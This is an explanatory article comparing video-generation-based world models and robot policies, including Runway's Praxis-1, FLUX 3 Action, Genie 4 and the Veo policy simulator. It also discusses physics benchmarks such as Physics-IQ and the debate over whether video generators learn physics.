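| Test | Attempts per model | Praxis-1 | FLUX 3 Action | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboLab-120, simulated | 1,200 | 46.2% | 42.9% | Cosmos 3 Nano 36.8%, π0.5 28.0% |
| Simple tasks on a real Franka FR3 arm | 100 | 88% | 80% | |
| SimplerEnv, simulated | | 80.0% | not tested | RT-1 52.4% |

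On RoboLab, Praxis-1 completed 555 attempts and FLUX 3 Action completed 515. Two equally good policies would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Black Forest Labs measured its model more precisely at 42.2%, and chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between Praxis-1 and that figure. Praxis-1 is therefore probably slightly better on these tasks, but it has nearly four times as many parameters, so its lead may come from its size rather than from Runway's longer experience with video.

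Runway calls Praxis-1 the best world action model on the leaderboard. This is correct by NVIDIA's labels, but the table in Runway's release post omits the four systems that rank higher. NVIDIA labels one of them, Lakeside, "LWM", so Runway's claim depends partly on that classification.

The real-arm figures come from Spider's Web, which reports that the tasks included moving objects from one place to another. The gap of eight successes could easily be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing an 88% success rate from an 80% one would take about 330 attempts with each policy.

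For SimplerEnv, Runway fine-tuned Praxis-1 for the Google robot that the RT-1 policy controls, a robot absent from Praxis-1's earlier training. This is good evidence that the model can adapt to a new robot, but RT-1 dates from 2022, so the result is a poor measure of how Praxis-1 compares with current rivals. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway publie Praxis-1, un modèle d'action du monde à poids ouverts* (2026) adds that a score after targeted fine-tuning doesn't show that the model generalises without it.

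According to the same article, Runway acknowledges that Praxis-1 struggles with objects that look alike, ambiguous instructions and tasks with many steps. In September, the company had used a video of the model finding one target among many near-identical objects to show that it could handle cases where other policies usually fail. Both accounts can be true if the model succeeds only some of the time, so a success rate is more useful than a selected clip.

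O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, also considers it an open question whether world action models can cope with contact problems that the cameras barely show. For example, a video model may predict a smooth grasp, but a plank can slip or catch on another. None of the three tests isolates such cases.

### Runway's reasons and business model

When it launched GWM-1, Runway argued that language models alone won't solve problems in robotics, disease or scientific discovery. It believes progress in these areas requires trial and error, which a simulator makes faster and safer. Its more practical argument for Praxis-1 is that people film more of everyday life each day than any laboratory could record with robots. Runway already had the video models and computing infrastructure, so robotics gives it a second use for an investment that film customers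 helped pay for.

Runway presents the open release as a contribution to American leadership in physical AI, which it says requires models that hardware makers can inspect and adapt. It also links the release to its work with NVIDIA in the Cosmos Coalition.

| | Runway | Black Forest Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route to robots | Video, then interactive simulators, then robot control | Images, then video, then robot control |
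| Open robot model | Praxis-1, November 2026 | FLUX 3 Action, September 2026 |
| Parameters | 27 billion | 7 billion |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | FLUX Kommunity License, reportedly non-commercial |
| Recent funding | $315 million, February 2026 | $300 million, December 2025 |

The two funding rounds were nearly the same size, so money doesn't obviously explain the different strategies. Runway worked on video for years before it turned to robots, and it has compared its simulator, GWM Robotics, with real results. Black Forest Labs came to video later but released its robot model first, and its smaller network is easier to run beside a machine.

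A manufacturer can adapt Praxis-1 and sell robots that use it without paying a licence fee, but probably can't do the same with FLUX 3 Action.

Runway has not embraced open weights in general. On its page for companies that want to license its models, it warns that "open weights hand you a weaker model and a to-do list". It also uses the page to offer robotics companies its world action model as a backbone for their own policies, and help deploying it. Runway can afford to give Praxis-1 away because its established income comes from video, and a robot maker that starts with the free weights may later pay for support or a stronger model.

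## Google DeepMind and OpenAI: generated worlds as simulators

OpenAI made the first prominent case for video generators as simulators in February 2024, more than two years before FLUX 3, in its report on the video model Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators*. According to The Decoder, OpenAI called further scaling "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world".

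Sora returned finished clips, so OpenAI's claim was about what the network had learned, much like Black Forest Labs' current claim for FLUX 3. OpenAI also listed failures that would make a simulator unreliable. Sora got the physics of breaking glass wrong, food didn't always change when someone ate it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. OpenAI expected larger models to solve these problems.

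OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, website and API, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), but said the Sora team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics". It did not name a model for that research. The app had reached the top of the iPhone App Store soon after its launch the previous September, but OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. By July, VentureBeat was describing Sora as discontinued. An OpenAI employee later used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model rather than a video simulator, to control a painting robot.

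Google DeepMind, by contrast, has turned the idea into something the public can use.

### Genie: a world generated one frame at a time

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a user can move through. A shortage of varied environments had held back the training of AI agents, and in December 2024 the company presented Genie 2 as an unlimited supply of new worlds for training and testing them (Google DeepMind, 2024). Genie 3 followed in August 2025. It ran at 720p, and The Decoder reported that its worlds stayed consistent for several minutes. In January 2026, Google opened an experimental version, Project Genie, to American subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026).

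The researchers told heise online (*Like 2021 with LLMs*) that they were thinking mainly of robotics and simulating disasters, although games are the obvious use.

The user starts by describing a scene or providing an image, then moves around the scene with the keyboard. Like Runway's GWM-1, Genie generates each new frame from recent frames and the user's latest action.

In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a Genie researcher explains that Genie has no game engine running in the background. If the user bumps into a ball, the ball rolls because the network predicts frames in which it rolls.

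Genie has the same kind of memory limit as NVIDIA's interactive models. According to The Decoder, Genie 3 uses up to a minute of earlier detail to generate each new frame, so a house that has been out of view for longer may look different when the player turns back.

A game engine doesn't have this problem. It stores whether a door is locked and keeps that fact until something changes it, however long the player stays away (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*).

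### Genie 4

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version on 27 October. It adds sound, more natural human movement and better physics, and lets users change a running scene by typing, for example to start a storm or introduce a character. Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and to developers through the Gemini API a day later (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

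According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), Genie 4 generates 24 frames per second at 720p. It responds to a key press in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection, and to typed changes in one to two seconds. Control becomes jerky if the connection alone adds more than 150 milliseconds of delay, and Google serves the model only from data centres in the United States.

At 24 frames per second, a delay of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds is about 5 to 12 frames. Someone exploring a castle may hardly mind, but an agent that learned to catch a ball with this delay would get used to a world that responds late.

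Sources differ on how long a Genie 4 session can last. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives around a minute of continuous interaction. According to 凤凰网, Google has extended Genie 3 sessions to three minutes, which is longer than either figure for Genie 4.

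Genie 4 still generates new frames from a rolling window of recent ones and doesn't build a lasting 3D scene. Users can't return to a world after the session ends. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details can drift and objects can change or disappear, especially in long sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around.

Popular AI collected examples that viewers had spotted in Google's launch footage. A castle tower changed from square to round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist described in the prompt as bareheaded acquired a helmet. Google shortened the recordings, so more time may have passed in the actual session. But if Genie 4's memory is at least as long as Genie 3's, it may well have still covered the original tower, in which case a longer memory alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake. Popular AI adds that such errors show that any internal map the network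 has of the scene is unreliable, but don't prove that it lacks one.

Developers pay about $6.05 per minute. At Google's rate of $17.50 per million tokens of video output, that works out at about 240 tokens per frame:

6.05 / 17.50 × 1,000,000 / (60 × 24) ≈ 240

At this price, the model is affordable for testing an agent but expensive for training one. A test the size of Runway's, which rated 1,450 simulated robot attempts of up to 30 seconds each, would cost at most about $4,400. Training an agent for 10,000 hours would cost $3.6 million. It would also take at least six weeks, because Google allows even its highest-tier customers only ten sessions at a time. Google's own researchers don't face this price or the session limit.

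### Gemini Omni and the hidden director

Genie 4 relies on two other Google models. One of them is Gemini Omni, the video and audio model that tied with FLUX 3 in Black Forest Labs' preference tests. Google DeepMind says Omni "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior", but the product page doesn't explain whether Genie 4 started from Omni's weights, was trained on its output or uses it in some other way.

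Omni is also a standalone product that generates clips and lets users edit them through conversation. gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026) gives a price of $0.07 per second at 720p, or $4.20 per minute. Google therefore charges 44% more per minute for output the user can steer than for finished clips.

The second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, directs events. Gangwar says it breaks a request into smaller steps, monitors the frames as Genie 4 generates them, and revises the steps if the user changes something. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) reports that the team calls this combination of a language model and a diffusion model a "hybrid world model". To show why the two are combined, the article uses the example of a kitchen fire, which should lead to smoke, then sprinklers, then people's reactions. A video model alone can easily get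 this order wrong.

The director improves the stories but makes the claim about simulation harder to support. If the sprinklers start because Gemini's plan included them, the scene is evidence of the language model's knowledge of fires rather than of what the video model has learned about heat and water. A developer who wants to predict how a fire would spread through a real kitchen also needs the outcome to depend on the room rather than on a sensible script. Google DeepMind warns that Genie 4 can't yet reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, which also makes it harder to use for disaster training.

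Google's robotics experiment with Genie 4 has a similar limitation. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon, a larger reasoning model, plans a task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a text caption while the scene is running. Popular AI describes a demonstration in which a humanoid robot plays checkers. A caption such as "the robot picks up the red piece" states the result, so Genie 4 only has to make it look right. A real robot needs exact joint movements, and a small error would leave the piece on the board. The experiment could produce useful footage of robots at work, but it doesn't test whether a given command would succeed.

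### Testing robot policies inside Veo

Google DeepMind's robotics team has run that test with a different video model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Veo 2, a clip generator, on a large collection of robot recordings. Given an image of the scene and a series of future robot poses, the fine-tuned model generates the video that should result. It produces four views at once, from above, from the side and from both wrists, because the policies use all four cameras.

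The team tested eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that outputs 50 commands at a time, covering one second of movement. The versions controlled a two-armed robot in five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. The team used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, varying the objects' positions and the wording, including typos and other languages. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The team then compared the results with attempts on the real robot. Including later tests in altered scenes, the study used more than 1,600 real attempts.

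The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and the simulated and real success rates rose together. But the simulated rates were too low to predict the real ones.

To measure how well the rankings agreed, Choromanski and colleagues used the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the worst ranking mistake that involves that policy, measured by the real difference in success rate, and then averages over all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time in reality but 40%, 20% and 25% in simulation. The simulator wrongly puts the third ahead of the second, and the real difference between those two is 0.10. The first policy has no mistake, so the result is

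(0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.07

where 0 means no mistakes. The measure treats a mix-up between two nearly equal policies as minor, which is sensible because the real scores are uncertain too. If each policy attempted each of the 80 combinations once, chance alone could move a real score near 50% by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

A conventional simulator needs a digital model of every object, and soft objects are especially hard to simulate. A video model needs only a picture, so the team could create new situations with an image editor. They changed the background, added small or large soft toys as distractions, or told the robot to handle an object it had never trained on. A second version of Veo 2 generated the other three camera views. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props.

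For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distractions would do the least harm, a new background more, and a new object the most. The rank violation was 0.06, and the correlation with real success rates was 0.86. That correlation comes from only a handful of conditions. If there were five, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.99, so the correct ordering is more informative than the correlation.

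The videos also showed why the policy failed. When the team told it to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a familiar banana instead. More practice at grasping wouldn't fix this failure to follow the instruction.

The most distinctive use is safety testing in situations too dangerous to try with people. In one simulated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues reproduced both failures with real props, which shows that the simulator can find real hazards. To rely on it, a safety team would also need to know how many hazards it misses and how many it predicts falsely.

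Some of the remaining problems resemble the ones OpenAI described in 2024. Contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate, and in one example an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each attempt was also limited to eight seconds. Choromanski and colleagues saw consistent simulations of a minute or more as a goal for later work. Two months later, Runway's GWM Robotics reached 30 seconds and ranked eight policies similarly well.

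Genie 4 can run for longer than either, but its public controls are a keyboard, a mouse and text. Google hasn't yet offered one model that combines Genie's duration with the Veo simulator's robot controls.

### One cup, three kinds of model

A cup near the edge of a table illustrates how the uses of video generation differ. Suppose the cup's base is 8 cm wide and its nearest side is 4 cm from the edge, which puts the centre of the base 8 cm from the edge. If a robot's gripper slowly pushes the cup 6 cm towards the edge, 2 cm of the base will stick out, but the cup will stay on the table. If the gripper pushes it 9 cm, the centre will pass the edge and the cup will fall.

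A clip generator takes a picture of the table and a description, such as "a gripper pushes the cup toward the edge", and generates a clip that fits the description. The cup may stop in one run and fall in the next, and neither is wrong, because the prompt doesn't specify how far the gripper pushes it. If the user writes that the cup falls, it will probably fall even if the gripper moves it only 6 cm, because the model is meant to make the user's chosen ending look convincing.

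An interactive simulator receives the same picture and a command, and can't change either. A user can send the 6 cm push, return to the opening picture, and send the 9 cm push. A good simulator shows the cup staying on the table the first time and falling the second. It should also still show the cup on the floor if the camera turns away and comes back. The Veo simulator accepts this kind of command. In Genie 4, a user could walk up to the table or type "the cup falls", and the typed command would give Genie 4 much the same task as a clip generator.

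A world action model receives the picture and a task, such as "put the cup on the tray". It outputs commands that close the gripper around the cup and lift it, along with a video of the cup leaving the table. It doesn't need to show what a 9 cm push would do, because a good policy would never propose one. If the cup reaches the tray, its commands worked, but the model may have learned only that successful demonstrations lift cups instead of pushing them.

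| | Clip generator | Interactive simulator | World action model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user supplies | A picture and a description | A picture and each command | A picture and a task |
| The model decides | Whatever the description leaves open | Only the consequences | The commands and the expected result |
| The 9 cm push | Can end either way | Should tip the cup over | Should not occur |
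| Most direct test | Does the clip look real and match the prompt? | Does a real cup do the same after the same command? | Does the cup reach the tray? |
| Google | Gemini Omni, Veo | Genie 4, the Veo simulator | None among the models described here |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX 3 Video | None released | FLUX 3 Action |

Google has no entry for world action models because the Gemini Robotics policies in the Veo study predict only commands. Google has so far divided the work among specialised models that support one another, while Black Forest Labs is trying to build its products on one shared network.

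### What FLUX 3 lacks

FLUX 3 Video and FLUX 3 Action serve the first and third of these uses. None of the four products in Black Forest Labs' July plan was an interactive simulator, and none of the models it had released by early December responds to a user in real time.

A patient user could approximate a simulator with FLUX 3 Video, which can continue up to four seconds of existing footage. They could generate a short clip, describe what should happen next, and ask for a continuation, as in a turn-based game. But they would still be describing events rather than sending commands, and each turn would depend on only a few seconds of earlier footage.

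Black Forest Labs already has several of the parts it would need to build an interactive simulator. Its training data for FLUX 3 Action include video games, whose recordings can pair each frame with the player's key press, and it has distilled the robot model to a single denoising step. The remaining work would resemble NVIDIA's conversion of Cosmos 3 into such a simulator.

FLUX 3 Action may offer a shortcut. It denoises video and commands together, so a researcher with the published weights could fix the commands and generate only the video. A simple first experiment would be to give it the 6 cm and 9 cm pushes. Because the model was trained to generate good commands, its video might not follow commands that no sensible policy would produce. If so, fine-tuning it on recordings of failed attempts might help.

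mimic robotics and BMW could supply a harder test. If they recorded the commands in their November study, they could replay FLUX-mimic's 78 attempts with dexterous hands in a simulator built on FLUX 3 and check whether it predicted the same 13 failures.

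## Do video generators learn physics?

Most companies that turn video models into world models argue that realistic video requires correct motion and contact, so a network that generates it well must have learned how the world behaves. In the launch post for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs writes that "the motion has to obey the mass". In its post on mimic, the company adds that a network that both generates video and controls robots "was never really only a content creation model".

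The weakest step in the argument is the one from generating realistic video to predicting what will happen. A grey ball dropped onto a pillow will sink in if it is steel and stay on top if it is painted foam. Video of either outcome looks realistic to a viewer who doesn't know what the ball is made of, but a robot that has to catch the ball needs to predict which one will happen.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the debate. Those who think video generators can learn physics point out that language models learn grammar just by predicting text. They argue that predicting the next frame could teach a network about gravity in the same way, because it can't continue a video of a falling cup without learning something about how cups fall.

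Sceptics reply that a network that learns only by watching can't intervene in events, so it struggles to tell causes from coincidences. It can also take shortcuts by reproducing common patterns from its training data. In an early trial, Motamed and colleagues gave Google's video model Lumiere a clip of balls colliding on a red pool table, and it immediately turned the table green. Green is the usual colour for pool tables, but it was the wrong prediction for this clip.

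### Filmed experiments as a test

Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called Physics-IQ to test prediction directly. They filmed 66 real experiments on solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. In others, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper lands on a pillow. They filmed each experiment twice from three camera angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

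Each model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds. Most also receive a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome. The model then generates the next five seconds, and software compares them with what happened in the original video. For the dominoes, the first three seconds end when the first domino has tipped but not yet touched the second.

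Four metrics measure the match:

- **Spatial overlap:** whether things move in the right places.
- **Overlap in space and time:** whether they move there at the right moment.
- **Weighted overlap:** whether the amount of movement in each place is right. This distinguishes a pendulum, which keeps returning to the same spot, from a ball that passes once.
- **Pixel error:** the average squared difference in colour and brightness.

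Overlap is measured as intersection over union, which is the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where at least one does. If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 100 squares of the picture, 60 of them the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. A generated ball that follows the right path one second late scores well on spatial overlap but badly on overlap in space and time.

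Even two real takes of an experiment don't match perfectly, because a splash or a rolling ball never repeats exactly. Their average spatial overlap is only 0.68. Motamed and colleagues therefore set the agreement between real takes as the ceiling, which corresponds to a score of 100. If S, T and W are the three overlaps, E is the pixel error, and an asterisk marks the value for two real takes, the score is 100 times

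⅓ (S/S* + T/T* + W/W*) − (E − E*)

For example, if all three overlaps are half as large as those between real takes, and the pixel error is 0.010 instead of 0.002, the result is 0.5 − 0.008 = 0.492, or 49.2 points. Making the pixel error five times as large lowers the score by only 0.8 points, so the score depends almost entirely on where and when things move.

### Early results and later progress

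The early models scored far below the ceiling. Motamed and colleagues also measured realism. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts images and video, pairs of real and generated videos of the same experiment and asked it which was generated. If the generated videos looked perfectly real, Gemini would be right 50% of the time, by guessing.

| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score | Gemini spotted the generated video |
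| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoPoet (Google) | Three seconds of video or less | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere (Google) | Three seconds of video or less | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora (OpenAI) | One frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's videos looked the most real but scored the lowest of all eight versions tested. This is direct evidence that a model can make realistic videos without understanding physics, but it is weaker than it looks because Sora often cut to another camera angle when told to keep the camera still. The metrics count each cut as movement, so Sora lost points for the cuts as well as for poor physics.

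Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism and physical understanding are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They found no statistically significant correlation, but with eight results a correlation would need to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be significant. They could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

In a Runway Gen 3 video of a burning match approaching a glass of water, a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire from the match. Each frame looked realistic, but the sequence was impossible. However, VideoPoet correctly showed paint smearing on glass, and Runway Gen 3 convincingly showed red liquid being poured over a rubber duck.

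Scores have since risen considerably. Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ* project page lists a score of 56.0 for the video model MAGI-1 in April 2025, with video as input. The model scored only 30.2 when given a single frame.

The gap shows how much the input matters. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't reveal whether the ball is rising or falling, so even a physicist would have to guess what happens next. A few seconds of video supply the speed and direction. A ranking that mixes the two kinds of input therefore partly measures how much information each model received.

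*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published score as of June 2026 was 62.6, and that the leading method was still well below the ceiling on every metric.

### Problems with the score

Rädsch and colleagues also audited the benchmark, with two of its creators as advisers. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or incorrect descriptions. One description mentioned a tennis ball rolling towards a duck without indicating the ball's speed, so a model could reasonably let the ball stop short. In 59 videos, something unrelated to the experiment moved, and models lost points for not predicting that movement.

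The revised version rewrites the descriptions, removes the unrelated movement and scores each video separately. It also gives pixel error a quarter of the weight. In the example above, the three overlaps would each still score 0.5, but the pixel error would score 0.002/0.010 = 0.2, for a total of 42.5 points.

The team tested six models, all starting from a single frame, with four complete runs each.

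| Model | Original test | Revised test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Four of the 15 pairs of models swapped order. The same three models stayed in the top three, so the original test could separate strong models from weak ones, but its exact ranking was unreliable.

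Sora 2's results show that a score can change a lot for reasons other than physics. One run on the original test scored 42.8 in October 2025, soon after the model's release. A run in December scored 13.5, and four runs in April 2026 averaged 12.7. All of these runs used the same descriptions, so something about the service had presumably changed. Better descriptions doubled the April score to 25.3, mainly by reducing unwanted camera movement.

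The result for Cosmos 3 Nano complicates NVIDIA's report of first place on Physics-IQ. Rädsch and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's official entry for Cosmos 3 used descriptions rewritten with PhyT2V, a method in which a language model repeatedly refines the prompt to make the physics more accurate. The audit gave Cosmos 3 Nano its descriptions without this rewriting. A language model may add to the prompt that a flame goes out in water, even if the video model would not have shown this otherwise, so such an entry measures the two models together.

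These problems affect how to read any ranking that includes FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs published no test of physical understanding at the July launch. FLUX 3 Video accepts an opening frame or up to four seconds of footage, so it can be tested with either kind of input. First place would mean more if the competing models received the same input. Developers can run the test themselves and submit their scores to Google DeepMind's leaderboard. In the audit, some models' results varied by about two points from run to run, so a small lead based on one run would be weak evidence that a model is better.

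The test videos have been free to download since early 2025. A model released in 2026 may have trained on them, or on videos of people repeating the experiments. Black Forest Labs keeps the names of its data suppliers confidential, so outsiders can't rule this out for FLUX 3. New experiments filmed after a model's release would avoid the problem.

Physics-IQ could also reveal more about cause and effect with its existing videos. Two of its experiments are nearly identical except for one deliberate change: one row of dominoes has a duck in the middle and the other doesn't. Scoring such pairs together would show whether a model changes its prediction correctly when the cause changes. A model that always topples the whole row does well on one of the two experiments, even though the duck has no effect on its prediction.

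### General laws or familiar cases

A low score on filmed experiments doesn't explain why a model fails, because the model's training data is usually unknown. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training video models on simulated mechanics, such as balls that roll steadily, fall or collide, so the researchers knew exactly which speeds and sizes the models had seen.

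The models predicted motion almost perfectly within the training range but failed outside it, and neither larger models nor more data of the same kind solved the problem. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the most similar training example and had not learned general laws. Larger training sets did help with new combinations of familiar elements.

A falling ball shows why this is hard to notice. Ignoring air resistance, the time a ball takes to fall from height h is

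t = √(2h/g)

where g is 9.8 m/s². A fall from 1 metre takes 0.45 seconds, one from 2 metres 0.64 seconds, and one from 4 metres 0.90 seconds. A model trained only on heights between 1 and 2 metres could memorise the correct times without learning the formula, and every test in that range would make it look like a physicist. If it copied the nearest example when asked about 4 metres, its ball would land after 0.64 seconds, about 30% too early. Many viewers wouldn't object, but a robot would miss the ball.

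Motamed and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding from research on simulated data that a video model can learn specific physical laws if the dataset is large enough. The two views are compatible if "learning a law" means predicting well across the range the data cover. FLUX 3's tens of millions of hours of training video cover far more cases than a set of simulated balls, so fewer everyday scenes fall outside that range.

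Rädsch and colleagues group the work of Kang's team with tests tied to synthetic environments, which lack the lighting and visual ambiguity of real footage. They describe a later benchmark, Morpheus, that returns to real laboratory experiments. It tracks an object's path in a generated video and checks whether quantities such as total energy and angular momentum stay constant when they should. This tests a law more directly than Physics-IQ, which never checks for conservation. But the method needs an object to track, so it doesn't suit splashes or spreading smoke.

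More recent models still have trouble with physical laws. 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026) reported in October that the best score on a new test by the company Einsia AI was only 57 points. Its examples are familiar scenes, including a falling ball, light striking a mirror and melting ice with a stone inside.

Melting ice shows the difference between learning a pattern and learning a physical law. When a plain ice cube floating in a glass of water melts, the water level stays the same. If the floating ice holds a stone, the level falls. A 100-gram stone held up by the ice displaces 100 millilitres of water, but once it sinks it displaces only its own volume, about 40 millilitres for ordinary rock. A network that has learned only what usually happens when ice melts would wrongly keep the level constant.

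A factory robot may not need a model that has learned general physical laws. If it handles the same foam covers all day, accurate predictions within a narrow range of conditions are enough, and more recordings can widen that range. The failure to learn general laws matters more for the claim that a general video model will handle tasks and objects it has never seen.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

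Yann LeCun objects to training models to predict pixels. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day, for example, training penalises a pixel predictor for every leaf it draws in the wrong place, even though nobody could predict the leaves and they don't affect the ball. LeCun proposes a network that predicts an abstract description of the future, which can leave out the leaves.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), released in 2025, follows this approach. An encoder turns video into features, and a second network predicts the features of hidden parts from those of visible parts. The encoder could give every video the same features, which would make prediction easy but useless. To prevent this, the features to be predicted come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

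Meta pretrained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that also takes robot commands as input. This version could pick up and place objects with Franka arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. To choose a movement, it predicted the features that different commands would produce and selected the commands whose predicted features were closest to those of a picture of the goal.

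V-JEPA 2 is a world model in the strict sense because it predicts the consequences of actions a robot may not take. It is also evidence that a robot can plan without generating video frames. But its results on simple pick-and-place tasks don't show that it would do better than a pixel-based model at handling cables or fitting parts tightly together.

Two papers led by Meta researchers used V-JEPA 2 to improve the physics of a pixel generator. *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined V-JEPA 2 with the generator MAGI-1. V-JEPA 2 scored the generator's output, and the system steered generation towards higher scores. This improved physical plausibility by about 6% and won a Physics-IQ competition at the computer vision conference ICCV.

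A follow-up, *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), set the record of 62.6. Its method needs no further training of the generator, only more computation during generation. But early in denoising, the unfinished video is too blurry for V-JEPA 2 to rate reliably. V-JEPA 2 also models weight and friction only to a limited extent, and a robot must account for both before lifting something.

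These results lend some support to both sides. V-JEPA 2 evidently contained information about physics that the generator wasn't using, which supports LeCun's view of what feature prediction can learn. But a rating can only help if the generator is able to produce a better video, so the generator must already have been capable of some correct behaviour, even though it didn't produce it reliably.

Supporters of generation can also reply that a company that sells video needs the pixels anyway, and that pixels make a prediction easy to inspect. Anyone can see a cup pass through a table in a video, but the same mistake in a list of abstract features is invisible until the robot acts on it.

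The two approaches have started to merge. Self-Flow, for example, adds a target much like V-JEPA 2's to FLUX 3's generative training.

### Video as a training signal

Robot control offers another way to find out what video training contributes. A world action model could benefit from video because it learned more during training, or because it predicts the future each time it acts. *Fast-WAM* (2026) aimed to separate these explanations.

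Fast-WAM connects a pretrained video generator to a smaller network that predicts robot commands. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. During training, the video network learns to remove noise from future frames, while the action network learns to predict the robot's commands.
2. Both networks use features of the current camera image. A mask prevents the action network from using anything in the future frames.
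3. When the robot is working, Fast-WAM processes the current image once and predicts the commands. It skips the future frames entirely, which it can do because the action network never relied on them.

In *Fast-WAM*, this design remained competitive with versions that generate a future before acting on it, both in simulation and on real robots. Removing the video task from training hurt performance much more than skipping the generated future did. FLUX-mimic likewise sorted foam covers less reliably when its training left out video prediction.

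Training on video can therefore help a robot even if the robot never generates a video of what will happen next. To predict how a drawer will open, the network has to represent where the handle is and which way the drawer slides, and the same information helps it choose a movement. This is a more modest benefit than having a simulator, but the robot can act with less computation and delay because it doesn't have to generate a video first.

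The later paper *iWAM* (2026) reports that on familiar tasks, Fast-WAM matched a policy that generates the future before acting, but it fell well behind that policy on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. The pretrained video model could still generalise to these new settings, but Fast-WAM's action network couldn't use this ability because it received only features of the current image.

The pattern resembles the one Kang and colleagues found with simulated balls. A shortcut from the current image to the right commands works well within the range of the training data. Outside that range, generating the future seems to give the policy information that the shortcut lacks. *iWAM* compares this to language models, which often generalise better when they use more computation before answering.

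Generating a complete video may still be unnecessary. A robot reaching for a cup needs to predict roughly where its hand and the cup will be, but not the pattern on the tablecloth. *iWAM* proposes training a network to extract the useful part of the predicted future in a single pass. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* instead has the policy first predict a short, compressed plan of how the task should progress, then use that plan to guide the commands.

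FLUX-mimic's single pass over noisy future frames is already a compromise of this kind. But Chisari and colleagues tested it only on tasks in its training data, so their results can't show whether one pass gives the robot enough information about the future when the task is new.
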